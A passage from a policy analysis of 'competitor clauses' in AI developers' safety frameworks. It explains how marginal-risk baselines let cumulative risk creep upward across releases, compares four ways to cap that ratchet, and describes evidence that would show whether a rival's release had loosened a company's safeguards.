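| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| Tenth | 259 | 10% | 159% |

After ten releases, the capability for harm is about 2.6 times what it was at the start:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59

Nobody has broken the rule, and every developer can truthfully say that it added only 10%. If some company released a model every two months, this would take less than two years. If the same 15% allowance were measured from the starting level, the rule would have blocked the second release.

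The forum calls this "risk creep". It also points out that an irresponsible company can raise the baseline for everyone with a single release. If the limit moves with the baseline, the least careful developer sets the level of danger that the others may add to.

Real steps can be much larger than 10%. Kimi K3 raised the best open-weight score on the hacking test ExploitBench by roughly a third, and GLM-5.3 then raised it by about 70%. Different testers produced the scores, though, and a benchmark doesn't measure harm directly. A strict 15% rule would have blocked both models, but none of the companies' provisions contains a number. OpenAI asks whether risk would "meaningfully" increase, and Amazon asks whether a model gives "material" uplift over what is publicly available, so a developer can decide what those words mean when it has a model to release.

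### Four ways to stop the ratchet

A regulator could cap the total increase as well as each step. With a cap of 50% above the starting level, the first four models in the example would pass and the fifth would not. This works if every developer obeys the cap. If one publishes the fifth model anyway, the others are again withholding models when anyone can download an equivalent. The cap is a fixed limit set somewhat higher, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

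Fixing the baseline at a past date keeps developers from losing track of how much capabilities have grown since then. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's earlier policy used a 2023 baseline for assessing risk before safeguards. Such a baseline becomes harder to test against as it ages, since researchers can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021. It also doesn't settle how a developer should respond to a rival's release. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to classify a model and a moving one to decide how strong its safeguards must be. It would therefore have to classify a model as highly capable even if ten rivals had matched it, which at least keeps the danger visible.

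Another approach is to count only models that nobody can withdraw. Suppose the best open-weight model has a capability for harm of 100, the best hosted model has 150, and a developer wants to publish weights at 140. The fairer comparison is with the open model, because the hosted one has filters and its developer can switch it off. The release then adds 40%, whereas it would seem to add nothing compared with the hosted model. This rule would also stop companies from citing rivals' unfinished models. It is the best baseline for decisions about open weights, but it only slows the ratchet, because each published model permanently raises the baseline for the next.

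The remaining approach is an agreement that makes competitor clauses unnecessary. The forum suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry norm and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check them. That would discourage any member from falling below the norm, but the norm itself could weaken over time. The six members whose frameworks the forum compares are all American, so an agreement among them wouldn't bind Moonshot or Z.ai.

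Governments could set rules that bind every developer within their borders. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. For open-weight models, when an agreement is reached matters as much as who joins it, because an agreement can't remove a dangerous model that is already public.

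### Evidence that a clause has loosened practice

Any use of OpenAI's clause should be public, because the company has to announce adjustments. An announcement would be good evidence that a rival's release had weakened OpenAI's safeguards. Silence would be weaker evidence that rivals had no influence, since the Safety Advisory Group can take their models into account without using the clause.

Comparing a company's safeguards before and after a rival's release would give better evidence. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of a fixed set of attacks in the spring and 80% in the autumn, on equally capable models, a rival's release in between might be the reason. Cost or customer complaints might also explain the change, so researchers would need to check whether companies without competitor clauses had weakened their safeguards too. Meta promises to publish test results, including refusal rates,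 for comparable models alongside its own. Over several releases, outsiders could see whether Meta's standards fall when its rivals' do.

Anthropic's Risk Reports offer a way to detect the ratchet, because the company promises to report absolute risk as well as any argument about its marginal contribution. If absolute risk rose from one report to the next while Anthropic kept describing its own share as small, that would match the pattern in the ten-release example. A company could also do the opposite, by strengthening its safeguards because a competitor had, as Anthropic's appendix intends, or by holding back a model even though an equivalent one was available.

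Developers could show most clearly whether a release depended on existing models by publishing two verdicts for each model, one against a fixed limit and one against what is already available. A model that failed the first but passed the second would have been released because of the models already available. Thinking Machines Lab published only the comparison with existing models when it released Inkling, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a fixed limit would have blocked the release.
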